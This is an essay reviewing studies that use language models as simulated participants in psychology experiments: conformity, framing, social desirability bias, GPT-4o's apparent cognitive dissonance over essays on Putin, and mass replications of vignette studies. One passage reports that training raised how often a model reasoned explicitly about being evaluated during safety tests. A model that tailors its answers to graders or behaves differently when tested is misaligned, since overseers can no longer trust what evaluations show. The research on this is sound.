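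Some of Han and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. The models matched items to traits almost perfectly, averaging 0.94 out of 1, but anyone who understands "talkative" can assign it to extraversion without having seen the questionnaire. When asked to write out an item from its number alone, the models produced text that was, on average, about as similar to the real item as a short definition of the trait would be. GPT-5 did much better. It could also hit a target score on request, missing by 0.1 points on average, but this too mainly requires understanding the item and the scale.

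Models also differ from people in that developers train them to follow instructions and to play the roles that prompts describe. A person who hears that a study is about conformity can ignore that information, but a model given the prompt "you are a participant in a conformity experiment" may reasonably treat it as a role to play. Woodley and colleagues' result therefore gives little reassurance about models.

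### Five experiments on one model

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested the effect of the name directly. The benchmark, PsyAgentBench, presents each experiment either by name, for example as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, or as a routine task with no psychological vocabulary. Each version uses either the textbook kind of material or invented material with the same structure. The prompt gives the model an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none. This makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions per experiment, and Bose ran each with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items. The published data contain 41,904 trials, including trials from two experiments that didn't work as intended.

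In Solomon Asch's original experiment, participants had to say which of three lines matched a reference line after several people working with Asch had given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them about a third of the time, although the right answer was obvious. In Bose's version, the model reads wrong answers from five scripted participants before answering. The invented version replaces the lines with strings of symbols.

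Bose ran the Asch experiment on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and on two Llama models, but ran the others only on gpt-oss-120B. These are its results without a personality:

| Effect | People | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
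| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two Llama models conformed less than 1% of the time whether or not the prompt named the experiment. When gpt-oss-120B conformed, its answers often showed that it had identified the correct line. In one, it gave that line's length as 15 units and then wrote that it was following the group.

A study that used only the named prompt could have reported that gpt-oss-120B is prone to social pressure. With that prompt and the symbols, the model conformed 39% of the time, close to the human rate of 37%. But it never followed the same five wrong answers in the blind prompt, which is strong evidence against a general tendency to conform on tasks this easy. It is weaker evidence about harder tasks, where other people's answers are informative. Bose cites earlier work, BenchForm, in which models often adopted the majority's answer to reasoning problems.

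Framing means that people choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. In the usual textbook problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and one programme will certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and will otherwise save nobody. Most people choose the certain option. If the problem instead says that 400 people will certainly die under the first programme, most people prefer the gamble. Bose measured the effect as:

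framing effect = share choosing the certain option (gains) − share choosing the certain option (losses)

In the blind condition, where the prompt did not name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the certain option, whether the outcomes were described as gains or losses. When the prompt named the experiment, it chose the certain option 99.4% of the time for gains but only 37.5% for losses, a difference of 62 percentage points. The difference grew to 79 points in an invented story about a logistics failure. But Bose used only one story of each kind, so a quirk of either story might explain the increase.

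### When the content decides the result

Naming the experiment made little difference to anchoring, the tendency for a number someone has just seen to pull their estimate towards it. Bose scored anchoring on an index where 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means the estimate moved all the way with it. People score about 0.49. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B gave the answer it knew and scored exactly 0. On questions about invented commodities, it more or less repeated the number in the prompt.

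Neither kind of question could easily have produced a humanlike result. A model that can already answer correctly does not need to adjust its answer toward the number it is given, and a model with no information about the commodity has only that number to use. Bose accepts that using it in that case may be rational rather than a bias. People usually have some idea of the answer, so a fair comparison would need questions on which the model also has partial information. Bose has not yet tried this.

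An overall score could be very misleading here. If a benchmark contained equal numbers of the two kinds of question and averaged the blind results, gpt-oss-120B would score (0 + 0.95) ÷ 2, or about 0.48 (this calculation is not in Bose's paper). That is almost exactly the human figure, even though the model did not respond as humans did on either kind of question.

The wording may also have determined the sunk-cost result. In this experiment, people tend to continue with a failing project because they have already spent money on it. The model showed almost no such tendency in any of the 12 conditions. But Bose's stories include the information that the project has poor prospects and that abandoning it is more cost-effective, so a careful reader would abandon it every time. Bose took the human figure from earlier studies and didn't give people these stories. The result shows that naming an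 experiment is not always enough to produce its effect. The phrase "sunk cost" may also affect the model differently from "conformity", since people usually write about sunk costs to warn against them.

In the fifth experiment, the model often refused the task. Psychologists have found that people favour members of their own group even when the groups mean almost nothing, such as people who prefer Klee's paintings and people who prefer Kandinsky's. Asked to divide points between such groups, gpt-oss-120B refused 14% of the time in the blind condition and 24% in the named one. When the prompt said a coin flip had decided the groups, naming the experiment lowered refusals from 19% to 10%. When the model answered in the named conditions, it showed some favouritism, but Bose warns against comparing these scores because refusals removed a different share of the answers from each condition. Bose's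 program at first counted the refusals as unreadable because it didn't recognise their curly apostrophes.

### Recognition, obedience or recall?

Naming the experiment could have produced conformity and framing effects in several ways. The model might recognise the experiment and act as a participant is expected to, like Orne's good subject. It might treat the word "conformity" as an instruction, since the word names the expected behaviour. Or it might reproduce the published result from memory.

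Exact recall doesn't fit the numbers well. A model reproducing the published conformity rate should have conformed about 37% of the time when the test used lines, not 83%. The framing effect also should not have been larger in an unfamiliar story if the model were recalling the published result. A vaguer memory is harder to exclude, since the model might have learned that people conform but not how often.

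Obedience to the name explains the conformity result better than the framing result. The word "framing" doesn't imply taking the certain option for gains and the gamble for losses, so gpt-oss-120B presumably needed to know something about how framing experiments turn out. Bose thinks the model may have learned a general script for such experiments and applied it to the new story.

Giving the experiment a wrong name would help separate these explanations. A researcher could give the model the Asch task but call it an anchoring study. If the model recognizes the experiment from the five wrong answers and only has to be told that it is a research participant, it should still conform. If the effect came from the word "conformity" or from what the model memorized about Asch, it should stop conforming. Bose proposes this test but has not run it. Separating the effect of the word's meaning from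 that of memorized material about Asch would take another test, such as mentioning Asch without the word "conformity" or describing an invented conformity study by an unknown psychologist.

Nobody asked Bose's models whether they recognised the experiments in the blind condition. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, did ask models this about two other classic studies. One was Joshua Knobe's finding that people call a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one. The other was the trust game, in which a player sends money to a partner who may or may not return some of it. They scored from 0 to 1 how far the models' answers and people's supported the same conclusion about whether an effect exists:

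| Model | Recognised Knobe's study | Agreement with people | Recognised the trust game | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 | 95% | 0.293 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5% | 0.997 | 65% | 0.353 |

The model Bose tested could therefore reproduce Knobe's result almost perfectly, though it could rarely identify the story's source. Both models usually recognised the trust game but failed to behave like people in it. When Liu and colleagues reworded the materials, or separately removed names of people and places, four models' average agreement fell by at most about 0.05. These checks covered only two studies, and a model might have learned how a story usually ends without being able to name its author. Still, recognising a study is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a humanlike result.

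### Blind prompts have problems too

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue against blind prompts when the aim is to predict how people will react to a change. Their example is the pricing study that Lin describes, which covered 40 grocery products at 11 prices each. When GPT-4o-mini was asked to fill in what it had paid for the product last time, its answer rose with the current price. In reality, the price an experimenter sets now can't change what a person has already paid.

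In a survey of about 1,000 Americans, demand fell as the price rose, whereas the demand simulated by the model increased at first. Giving the model a detailed customer to imitate helped only partly, while telling it how the experiment was designed improved the predictions for every model tested.

This advice is compatible with Bose's results if we separate information about the conditions from information about the kind of experiment. Telling a model that only the price differs between conditions prevents a mistaken guess about the shop, while telling it that it is in a framing experiment gives it a good idea of the expected answer. The two can overlap, because a model told that only the price differs may learn that it is in a pricing experiment and produce the falling demand curve found in economics textbooks. That hardly matters to a company that wants a forecast, but it is a serious problem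 for somebody who wants to know whether the model weighs prices as shoppers do.

### Personalities that contain the answer

Bose's personality descriptions have the same problem as the names. The agreeable one is "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly", and the disagreeable one is "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". In the Asch experiment, a model must choose between going along with a group and disagreeing with it, so each description is nearly an instruction to do one or the other.

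With the name and the agreeable description together, conformity on the line task rose to 97% in gpt-oss-120B and to 46% in Llama 3.3 70B, where the name alone had had no effect. The disagreeable description eliminated conformity in all three models. These results resemble research on people, which also links agreeableness to conformity, but a model that only followed the description would give the same answers. Bose therefore treats the results as effects of the descriptions and not of a personality trait.

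The Llama model's conformity fell from 46% to 4% when symbols replaced the lines, while gpt-oss-120B still conformed 86% of the time. Bose sees this as a sign that the Llama model relied on memories of the textbook task and gpt-oss-120B on something more general. But when gpt-oss-120B was given no personality, its conformity also fell by more than half with the switch to symbols. The two Llama models also sometimes got the symbols wrong with no group present, so the task was not equally difficult for all the models.

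In an experiment on returning favours, the description left no room for the favour to affect the model's response. Another participant either did or didn't do the model a favour, then asked for something costly. With the agreeable description, gpt-oss-120B always agreed, and with the disagreeable one it almost never did, whether or not it had received a favour.

Shared words don't explain everything, however. In the named framing experiment, the disagreeable description reversed the effect, from 0.62 to −0.32 on the textbook problem and from 0.79 to −0.46 on the invented one. Being "comfortable disagreeing with others" is no reason to gamble when the options are gains. The model may have used information about the usual results of such experiments to simulate a participant who does the opposite. When the textbook problem appeared without its name, the same description produced almost no framing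 effect (0.04).

A better description of an agreeable person would avoid the test's wording. It might include remembering birthdays and taking soup to sick neighbours, and leave the model to infer how such a person responds to a group. Bose plans a version that describes behaviour this way.

PsyAgentBench is so far the work of one independent researcher. Apart from the Asch experiment, it covers only one model, which is well behind the strongest models of 2026. Bose reports no formal statistical tests, though the change from 0% to 83% is far too large to be a sampling accident. However, the Llama results show that this change doesn't hold for language models in general.

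### Looking good on a personality test

Personality questionnaires produce another kind of demand, because most people can tell which answers make a good impression. Psychologists call the tendency to give those answers social desirability bias. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found this bias in every model they tested, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.

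In one study, language models answered a 100-item questionnaire on the five main personality traits, with the number of questions per prompt varying from 1 to 20. As that number rose, GPT-4's average score on a five-point scale went from 3.25 to 4.20 for conscientiousness and from 2.87 to 2.02 for neuroticism. Across the five traits, the average change was 1.20 times the standard deviation among people. Two people who differed by that much would seem to have noticeably different personalities.

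The likely reason is that several questions together reveal what the test is, even without its name. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five questions more than 90% of the time. Seeing many questions at once might affect the answers in other ways, for instance by encouraging consistency. But when Salecha and colleagues gave GPT-4 single questions and told it that they came from a personality survey, the effect was about the same as showing it five questions together.

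Rewording the questions didn't reduce the bias, so memorised wording is unlikely to explain it. A tendency to agree with everything explains at most part of it. Reversing all the items, so that agreement lowered the score, only reduced the change to 0.54 standard deviations.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine newer models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities and filled in a questionnaire twice, once told to answer honestly and once told to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, all nine models moved in the desirable direction on all five traits.

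This result is weaker evidence about spontaneous bias than Salecha and colleagues' result, because the instructions told the models to fake. It mainly shows that the questionnaire is easy to fake. Okada and colleagues then built a version that is harder to fake, in which the respondent chooses the better self-description from each of 30 pairs of statements. The statements in a pair concern different traits but are about equally flattering, so looking good provides little basis for choosing between them. All 45 comparisons (nine models on five traits each) had shown a statistically significant shift with ordinary ratings, but only 4 did with the pairs.

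A questionnaire that measured nothing would also resist faking, so Okada and colleagues checked whether the scores still matched the personalities they had assigned. The match was usually somewhat worse than with ordinary ratings, but most correlations stayed above 0.5. Part of the loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60. The results show that the format can remove much of the demand, but not that a model has a personality of its own, because the known personalities in this study were descriptions in the prompt.

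A broader explanation may be that training teaches models to respond to what a grader seems to be looking for. Models first read about evaluations in their training text. Developers then train them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produces high scores, and guessing what the grader is looking for can raise a score whenever the grading is imperfect. On this account, a model can learn the habit without any desire to please. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that during training aimed only at improving an experimental model's abilities, the share of test runs in which it explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Those were safety tests, and nobody has shown that the same habit affects answers to psychological vignettes. It could help explain why gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI trained to reason before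 answering, reacted to Asch's name when the two Llama models did not, but the models differ in many other ways.

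## GPT-4o and cognitive dissonance: agreement with the theory or with people?

Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel uncomfortable when their actions and beliefs conflict, and that they often relieve the discomfort by changing their beliefs. Psychologists often test the theory with an induced-compliance experiment, in which they get people to write an essay against their own view and then ask for their opinion. A student who opposes higher tuition fees, for example, might write in favour of them and afterwards object to them a little less.

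The theory also predicts that the student will change her mind more if she thinks she could have refused to write the essay, because then she can't explain writing it as following a professor's order. To test this, researchers tell a high-choice group that they are free to refuse and a low-choice group that they have to write the essay. Most psychology textbooks cover the theory and how researchers study it, so a language model's training data almost certainly includes both.

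### Six hundred words about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran this experiment on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their first study consisted of 150 conversations on the ChatGPT website. They asked for a positive essay of about 600 words on Vladimir Putin in 50 conversations, a negative one in another 50, and, as a control, an essay on the normal distribution (the bell curve) in the other 50. When requesting a Putin essay, the researchers wrote "You can freely choose which type of essay to write," but added that they already had a few essays of one kind and needed more of the other. Experimenters often put this gentle pressure on people too, because they need participants who feel free to refuse but write the essay anyway.

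The researchers then announced an unrelated task and asked GPT-4o for its "true perceptions" of Putin, not based on the essay. It rated his overall leadership, effect on Russia, economic policies and vision from 1 to 7. GPT-4o answered each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so it could see its essay but not its other ratings. Lehr and colleagues combined the four ratings into one score, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all conversations. GPT-4o averaged 1.04 after positive essays, 0.00 after control essays and −1.03 after negative ones.

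The second study had 900 conversations. In half of them, the researchers replaced the choice with an order, such as "you must write a pro-Putin essay", and ended with "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." These are the average scores:

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |

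The gap between positive and negative essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o had no choice and 2.32 when it did. The direction of the essay alone can therefore account for about three quarters of the larger gap, and the choice wording added the rest. This addition was statistically significant for both positive and negative essays. Lehr and colleagues had predicted that the wording would make no difference, and Lehr told Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, that the result "made my jaw drop".

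The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that, in the original ratings, GPT-4o scored Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write a positive essay about him than after choosing to write a negative one, and scored his effect on Russia 2 points higher. It also reports that the researchers confirmed the result with essays on China's president, Xi Jinping, and Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

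Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous by human standards. They used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Between positive and negative essays, d was 3.23 when the model was told which to write and 4.18 when it was given a choice. The comparison with people is unequal because a small standard deviation makes d large, and one model's ratings of Putin vary much less across repeated conversations than different people's ratings do. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, to take an invented figure, a shift of 1.5 points would give a d of only 1, even though it would be a big change of mind after one short essay.

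GPT-4o might have written better essays when it had a choice and then been swayed by them. To check this, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 Putin essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. Controlling for these ratings hardly reduced the effect of choice. The ratings can't capture everything in an essay, but the wording of the request probably mattered in some way other than by leading to better essays.

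### The essay is still there

People remember roughly what they wrote in an essay, but GPT-4o still has every word of its essay in its context window, the text a model can use to produce the next word. After 600 words of praise for Putin, a favourable rating is a more likely continuation. Lehr and colleagues call this a "context window effect". They accept that it may explain why GPT-4o's ratings shifted so much even when it was ordered to write the essay, since such a large shift under orders is unusual in experiments on people.

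They argue that the essay's presence in the context window can't explain the effect of choice, because the essay is there either way. In their view, choice can matter only if there is a self that made it. They conclude that GPT-4o has developed a "functional analog to the human sense of self". They add that this doesn't mean the model is conscious, and that it most likely mimics human characteristics.

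Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that the context window is not a rival hypothesis. Everything a model writes depends on the text in its context window, including the sentence about choosing freely. The effect of choice is therefore also a context window effect, and researchers still have to explain why that sentence produces it. Small changes in a prompt's wording or format can alter a model's answers dramatically, and explaining those changes does not require assuming that the model has a self.

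Cummins and colleagues also repeated the first study three times, with GPT-4o writing the essay in some conversations and the user's message supplying it in others. They ran the study on the ChatGPT website, then through OpenAI's programming interface, and then with the whole exchange in a single block of text that marked who had written what. The ratings shifted in the direction of the essay every time, whoever had written it. An essay by somebody else can't conflict with one's own behaviour, so the shift doesn't require dissonance.

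This is good evidence about the direction of the essay, though it doesn't entirely rule out a role for authorship. People also change their minds after reading other people's essays, and that doesn't disprove dissonance. Authorship plays a role if the shift is larger when the model wrote the essay itself. The three repetitions also don't test the effect of choice, because they used the first study's prompts, which always offered a choice.

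In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny treating the model as human, since they had written only of mimicry. They also present new data that they say "invalidate" the evidence in Cummins et al.'s letter. Data could do that by showing that GPT-4o's ratings shift more after it writes an essay than after it is given one. It would be more important to show that choice affects the shift only when the model wrote the essay, because the claim about a self depends on that link between choice and authorship.

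Cummins and colleagues therefore convincingly explain most of the result, the shift that GPT-4o showed even when it was told which essay to write. Lehr and colleagues are right that the essay's tone doesn't explain the rest, but they are too quick to infer a self from that.

### What a reader would make of the choice

In one of these conversations, the user insists that the writer praise Putin. In another, the user says that either a positive or a negative essay is fine, and the writer praises him. Most people who read both would probably think the second writer has a higher opinion of Putin, because the first had no choice. A model that continues each conversation consistently could give Putin higher ratings in the second for the same reason.

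This resembles Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which Lehr and colleagues mention as a rival to the idea that dissonance is discomfort. Bem thought that people infer their own attitudes partly from what they have done. But a model can draw this inference about any writer in a text without regarding the writer as itself.

The size of the choice effect fits this explanation fairly well. Compared with the control essays, having a choice added 0.29 to the shift after positive essays and 0.27 to the shift after negative ones. Dissonance theory requires an essay that contradicts the writer's view. If GPT-4o began with a low opinion of Putin, a negative essay would not have contradicted it, and choice should have made little difference there. The theory predicts equal effects only if the model started near the middle. But a reader who knows that the writer could have written the other essay can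 draw an equally strong inference from a positive or a negative one, whatever view the writer started with.

The prompts also differ in more than choice. The order for a positive essay states the required direction three times, while the choice prompt mentions it once, as a practical need, and ends by asking for a case "either" way. This repetition may have made the essay look like an exercise unrelated to the writer's views. The number of conversations doesn't solve this problem, because the ordered and free-choice conditions each used a single wording for all 300 of their Putin essays.

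An attempt to please the user is a less likely explanation. A user who orders praise for Putin without giving a reason sounds more like an admirer than one who has run short of positive essays. If GPT-4o had adjusted its ratings to please the user, it should have rated Putin higher after the order, but it did the opposite.

### The same experiment in 39 laboratories

Lehr and colleagues describe the effect of choice as well established in people. The largest test of this effect, *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024), did not find it. The researchers recruited 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries and analysed data from 3,822 of them. They based the design on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, in which students wrote in favour of banning alcohol on campus. That experiment had 30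 participants in three groups.

In the new version, experimenters told students that a university committee was considering raising tuition fees. (Two universities that charged no tuition used another policy.) One group had to write in favour of the increase, a second could choose whether to do so, and a third wrote a neutral essay suggesting other topics for the committee. The students had about four or five minutes to give up to three arguments, and then answered questions about the policy and how free they had felt.

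Students who argued for the tuition rise ended up less opposed to it than those who wrote the neutral essay. But the students who could choose did not differ significantly from those who could not. This pattern did not depend on the laboratory, which participants the researchers excluded, or how they measured attitudes. Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, that the effect of writing the essay tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. That effect is weaker support than an effect of choice would have been, because people who have to think of reasons for a tuition rise may simply find some of them persuasive.

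Critics of the replication questioned whether the low-choice students felt they had no choice. Eddie Harmon-Jones, who also worked on the GPT-4o study, and a co-author noted that these students rated their freedom at about the middle of the scale. If they felt moderately free, they may have felt dissonance too, which would hide the difference between the groups. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, suggested that people now feel free unless told otherwise, partly because consent forms stress that participation is voluntary. They reanalysed the data and found that among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer had changed their attitudes more.

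Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that the instructions did change how free students felt. They also looked at 61 earlier results on felt choice. The replication's low-choice students felt freer than most earlier low-choice groups, but in nine earlier studies the low-choice group felt even freer, and the researchers still interpreted their results as support for the theory. Strength of opinion might explain the reanalysis, since students with strong opinions may have both felt less free when arguing against them and been less likely to change them. Among students who wrote the neutral essay, those who felt freer changed less, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously explain.

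The two criticisms are also hard to combine. Harmon-Jones's criticism is strongest if a moderate feeling of freedom is enough to produce the full effect. Pauer and colleagues' analysis assumes that attitudes change more with every increase in felt freedom. If so, the difference between the groups should have had some effect, though perhaps one too small to detect. Sleegers and colleagues note that psychologists have never agreed which of these relationships is correct.

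Critics also blamed a short filler task before the essay, the length of the essay and the COVID-19 pandemic, which might have given students another explanation for feeling tense. Sleegers and colleagues answered that the filler task should have affected both groups equally. They added that if such a task can eliminate the effect, it is hard to see when anyone would experience it in ordinary life, since people are nearly always doing something beforehand. If students had blamed their tension on the pandemic, the effect of writing the essay should also have disappeared, but it did not.

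The older evidence for the choice effect is also less solid than one might expect from the number of studies. Sleegers and colleagues found 104 studies that used an essay and varied choice, with an average of about 17 people per condition. A study needs 86 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology (d = 0.43), and none of the earlier studies had that many. Nor did any of the researchers preregister their studies by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. The replication makes the textbook account much less certain, though it doesn't prove that choice never matters.

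### Whom does GPT-4o agree with?

If the replication is right, the prediction of dissonance theory and the behaviour of people come apart, and we can compare GPT-4o with each of them:

| | Attitude change under orders | Additional change with a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Classic dissonance theory | Little or none | Yes |
| People in 39 laboratories | Yes | No significant difference |
| GPT-4o | Yes, very large | Yes |

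GPT-4o reacted to writing the essay as people do, but it reacted to choice as the theory predicts. Its sensitivity to choice is therefore poor evidence of humanlike psychology, because according to the best available evidence, people in this experiment don't reliably show it. But GPT-4o was not simply reproducing the theory, since its ratings should then have barely changed when it was ordered to write the essay. It may have learned roughly that choice matters and added this to the essay's own effect, or it may have drawn the reader's inference described above, without any knowledge of the theory.

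If the critics of the replication are right, GPT-4o's behavior looks more like people's again. "I insist" is a much blunter order than most experimenters would give a student, so GPT-4o's no-choice condition may be closer to what the theory requires than the replication's low-choice condition was. A fair comparison would give people and models the same materials, such as the replication's instructions about tuition fees, for which thousands of people's answers already exist. If a model changed its ratings more when it had a choice, its behavior would fit the theory in a case where people's did not.

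*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) offers some evidence on what models do without the theory. It simulates people using agents that run on language models, each built to reason according to one psychological theory of attitude change. These agents reproduced the results of classic experiments, including one in which people describe a boring task as interesting. A minimal agent without any of the theories never changed its attitude in any condition. Building in the theories was reasonable because the researchers wanted to find out what each one implies, but it also produced the agreement with the classic results. The minimal agent's result counts against the idea that language models show dissonance wherever people are supposed to. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o and Putin, since the classic experiments don't involve writing 600 words of praise.

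Researchers could separate the explanations of GPT-4o's result by editing the conversation before they ask for the ratings. They could keep the request but replace the essay with a note that the model had written a positive one. The model would then still have a record of having written the essay but could not see the text, much like a person who has handed in an essay. If the shift nearly disappeared, the words of the essay were responsible for it, while any remaining shift would have to come from the request and the fact of having written the essay. Other researchers have already hidden a model's earlier output in this way. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models were more confident in an earlier answer, and more reluctant to change it, when they could see it.

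Swapping the essays would be a better check on quality than Claude's ratings. Researchers could put an essay that GPT-4o wrote under orders into a conversation that offered a choice, and vice versa. If choice still had an effect, the essay could not be the cause, because the words would be identical in both conditions.

To test for a self, the researchers would need to vary who wrote the essay as well as whether the writer had a choice. In half of the conversations, the user would say that a colleague had written the essay, either freely or under orders, and then ask GPT-4o for its own view of Putin. If the colleague's freedom affected the ratings as much as the model's own, the effect would have nothing to do with the model's sense of itself. Lehr and colleagues' interpretation would be much better supported if the ratings changed only with the model's own freedom.

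The request should also not resemble the original experiments. Lehr and colleagues based their choice wording on common practice in dissonance research, and their prompt begins by mentioning a future study, so GPT-4o may have responded to a familiar experiment even though nobody named it. An everyday request could offer the same freedom. For example, an editor might write that the next piece in a debate series is the case for Putin, but that the writer can choose the case against him instead. Comparing several such offers with several orders of varying bluntness would show whether the effect depends on freedom of choice or only on the particular sentences that Lehr and colleagues used. In the interview with Dolan, Lehr also asked whether other models would show the effect.

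## Replications of whole libraries of vignette experiments

GPT-4o showed an effect of choice that thousands of people in 39 laboratories did not. One such case could be an accident, but researchers have also run language models through dozens or hundreds of published experiments at a time. Some of these experiments had produced null results in people, meaning that the difference between two conditions was not statistically significant because chance could easily have produced it.

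Null results are useful here because journals mostly publish experiments in which people did what the researchers expected. Tsinghua SEM (2025), a business school in Beijing, uses as an example the typical hypothesis that rewards increase motivation at work. Suppose that some participants read about an employee who gets a bonus, others read about one who doesn't, and all of them rate how motivated they would feel in her place. A participant or model sees only one version, but almost any reader knows that bonuses are supposed to motivate people. If people's ratings are higher with the bonus, a model that shows the same effect may have predicted people's responses or may have worked out what the researchers expected. If people's ratings don't differ, these two explanations can be distinguished, because a model that follows the researchers' expectation will show an effect that people didn't.

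Some null results don't have this use, because researchers also measure things that they expect to stay the same.

### 156 experiments and three models

The largest test of this kind began at the same business school. In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) gave GPT-4 the materials of 154 experiments from social science journals and analysed its answers as if they came from participants. The experiments contained 618 main effects, such as the effect of a bonus on motivation, and 138 interactions, in which an effect depends on a second factor. For example, a bonus might motivate people only if their colleagues don't get a bigger one.

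The version published in 2025 covers 156 experiments and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The updated figures for main effects and null results are in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, and those for interactions are in Hoq and Weninger (2026), *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*:

| | GPT-4, 2024 version | Three models, 2025 version |
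|---|---|---|
| Main effects reproduced | 76% | 73–81% |
| Interactions reproduced | 47% | 46–63% |
| Null results that became significant | 71.6% | 68–83% |

A model reproduced an effect if its result was significant and in the same direction as the original. The first row has attracted most of the attention, but it means little without the last one. Suppose we know that GPT-4 shows a significant effect and want to know whether people would. The figures from 2024 give a rough likelihood ratio:

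P(GPT-4 shows an effect, if people did) ÷ P(GPT-4 shows an effect, if people did not) = 0.76 ÷ 0.716 ≈ 1.06

That is the same ratio as in the invented example of Dana's story, where a match raised belief from 50% to about 51%. The ratio is slightly too low, because the 76% leaves out significant results in the wrong direction. But even if GPT-4 had shown a significant effect in every case where people did, the ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.716, or 1.40, and belief would rise to 58%.

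GPT-4 also predicted effect sizes poorly. Only 19% of its confidence intervals, the ranges of effect sizes compatible with its answers, contained the original effect size. Most of its effects were above the upper end of the original study's confidence interval.

However, the models did not always produce the results the researchers hoped for. They reproduced far fewer effects when the experiment was about race or gender, and they tended to choose ethically safe answers even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms. When a vignette describes the same job applicant once as a man and once as a woman, the hypothesis is very easy to guess, but the model can still fail to show the predicted effect, apparently because of how its developer trained it.

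The researchers also didn't always give the models the same text that the original participants had read. They adapted the materials, added explanations, and set constraints to simulate different kinds of people. Li compared this to working with human participants, who "sometimes … skim and miss key information, so we highlight it." Some of these changes may have been needed to get usable answers. But in a vignette experiment, the key information is often the sentence that differs between conditions, and highlighting it would tend to enlarge the effect.

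### Other reasons for finding too much

A model can turn a null result into a significant one without having guessed any hypothesis. Li's own explanation is that people are distracted and differ from each other, while repeated runs of a model are essentially the same respondent. The usual test for comparing two groups of equal size shows why this matters:

t = difference between the averages ÷ (standard deviation × √(2 ÷ number per group))

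A result is significant if t is more than about 2. Suppose a change in a vignette moves the average answer by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, in both people and the model. With 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 1.5, t is 0.94, and the researchers report a null result. If the model's answers have a standard deviation of only 0.5, t is 2.83, and the same difference is significant.

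Running the model more often has a similar effect. With 1,000 answers per group, t would be 2.98 even if the model's answers varied as much as people's. Whether a model "reproduces" a null result therefore depends partly on how many times the researchers run it. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which covers 133 published findings about the media, counts a null result as reproduced if the model's result is not significant either, a standard any model can meet if the researchers run it few enough times.

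Low variance and large samples only make an existing difference easier to detect, so the model's average answer must still have changed between the two versions. The model may have inferred what the manipulation was supposed to do, or almost any change in wording may shift its answers a little. The direction of the false positives would help to distinguish these explanations, which the percentage of significant results can't do. Most of the false positives should go the way the researchers predicted if the models were following the hypothesis, but about half should go each way if the models were just sensitive to wording.

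The original null results may also be wrong. If an effect is real but small (0.2 standard deviations), an experiment with 50 people per group has only about a 17% chance of detecting it. A model that shows the effect would match people in general, even though its result differs from the published one.

But published positive results are often wrong too, which makes the models look worse. *Reproducibility* (2025) recounts how the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies with new participants. Only 36% produced a significant result in the original direction, and the effects were on average half as large as the originals. Those were different studies from a different period, so we can't directly compare 36% with the models' 73% to 81%. Still, it would be surprising if nearly 80% of Cui and colleagues' main effects appeared again in new human participants. Some of the models'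 successes probably match published effects that new participants wouldn't show. And if the published effect sizes were too large, the models' even larger ones are further from people's than the comparison with the published studies suggests.

### Studies that failed with thousands of people

A better set of null results comes from Many Labs 2, which repeated 28 published studies, mostly with much larger samples. In one study, participants considered travelling 20 minutes to another shop to save $20. The original, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, had 181 participants, and the replication had 7,228. Both found that people are more willing to make the trip if the item costs $30 than if it costs $250. If a study fails to replicate with a sample that large, too few participants is not a plausible explanation.

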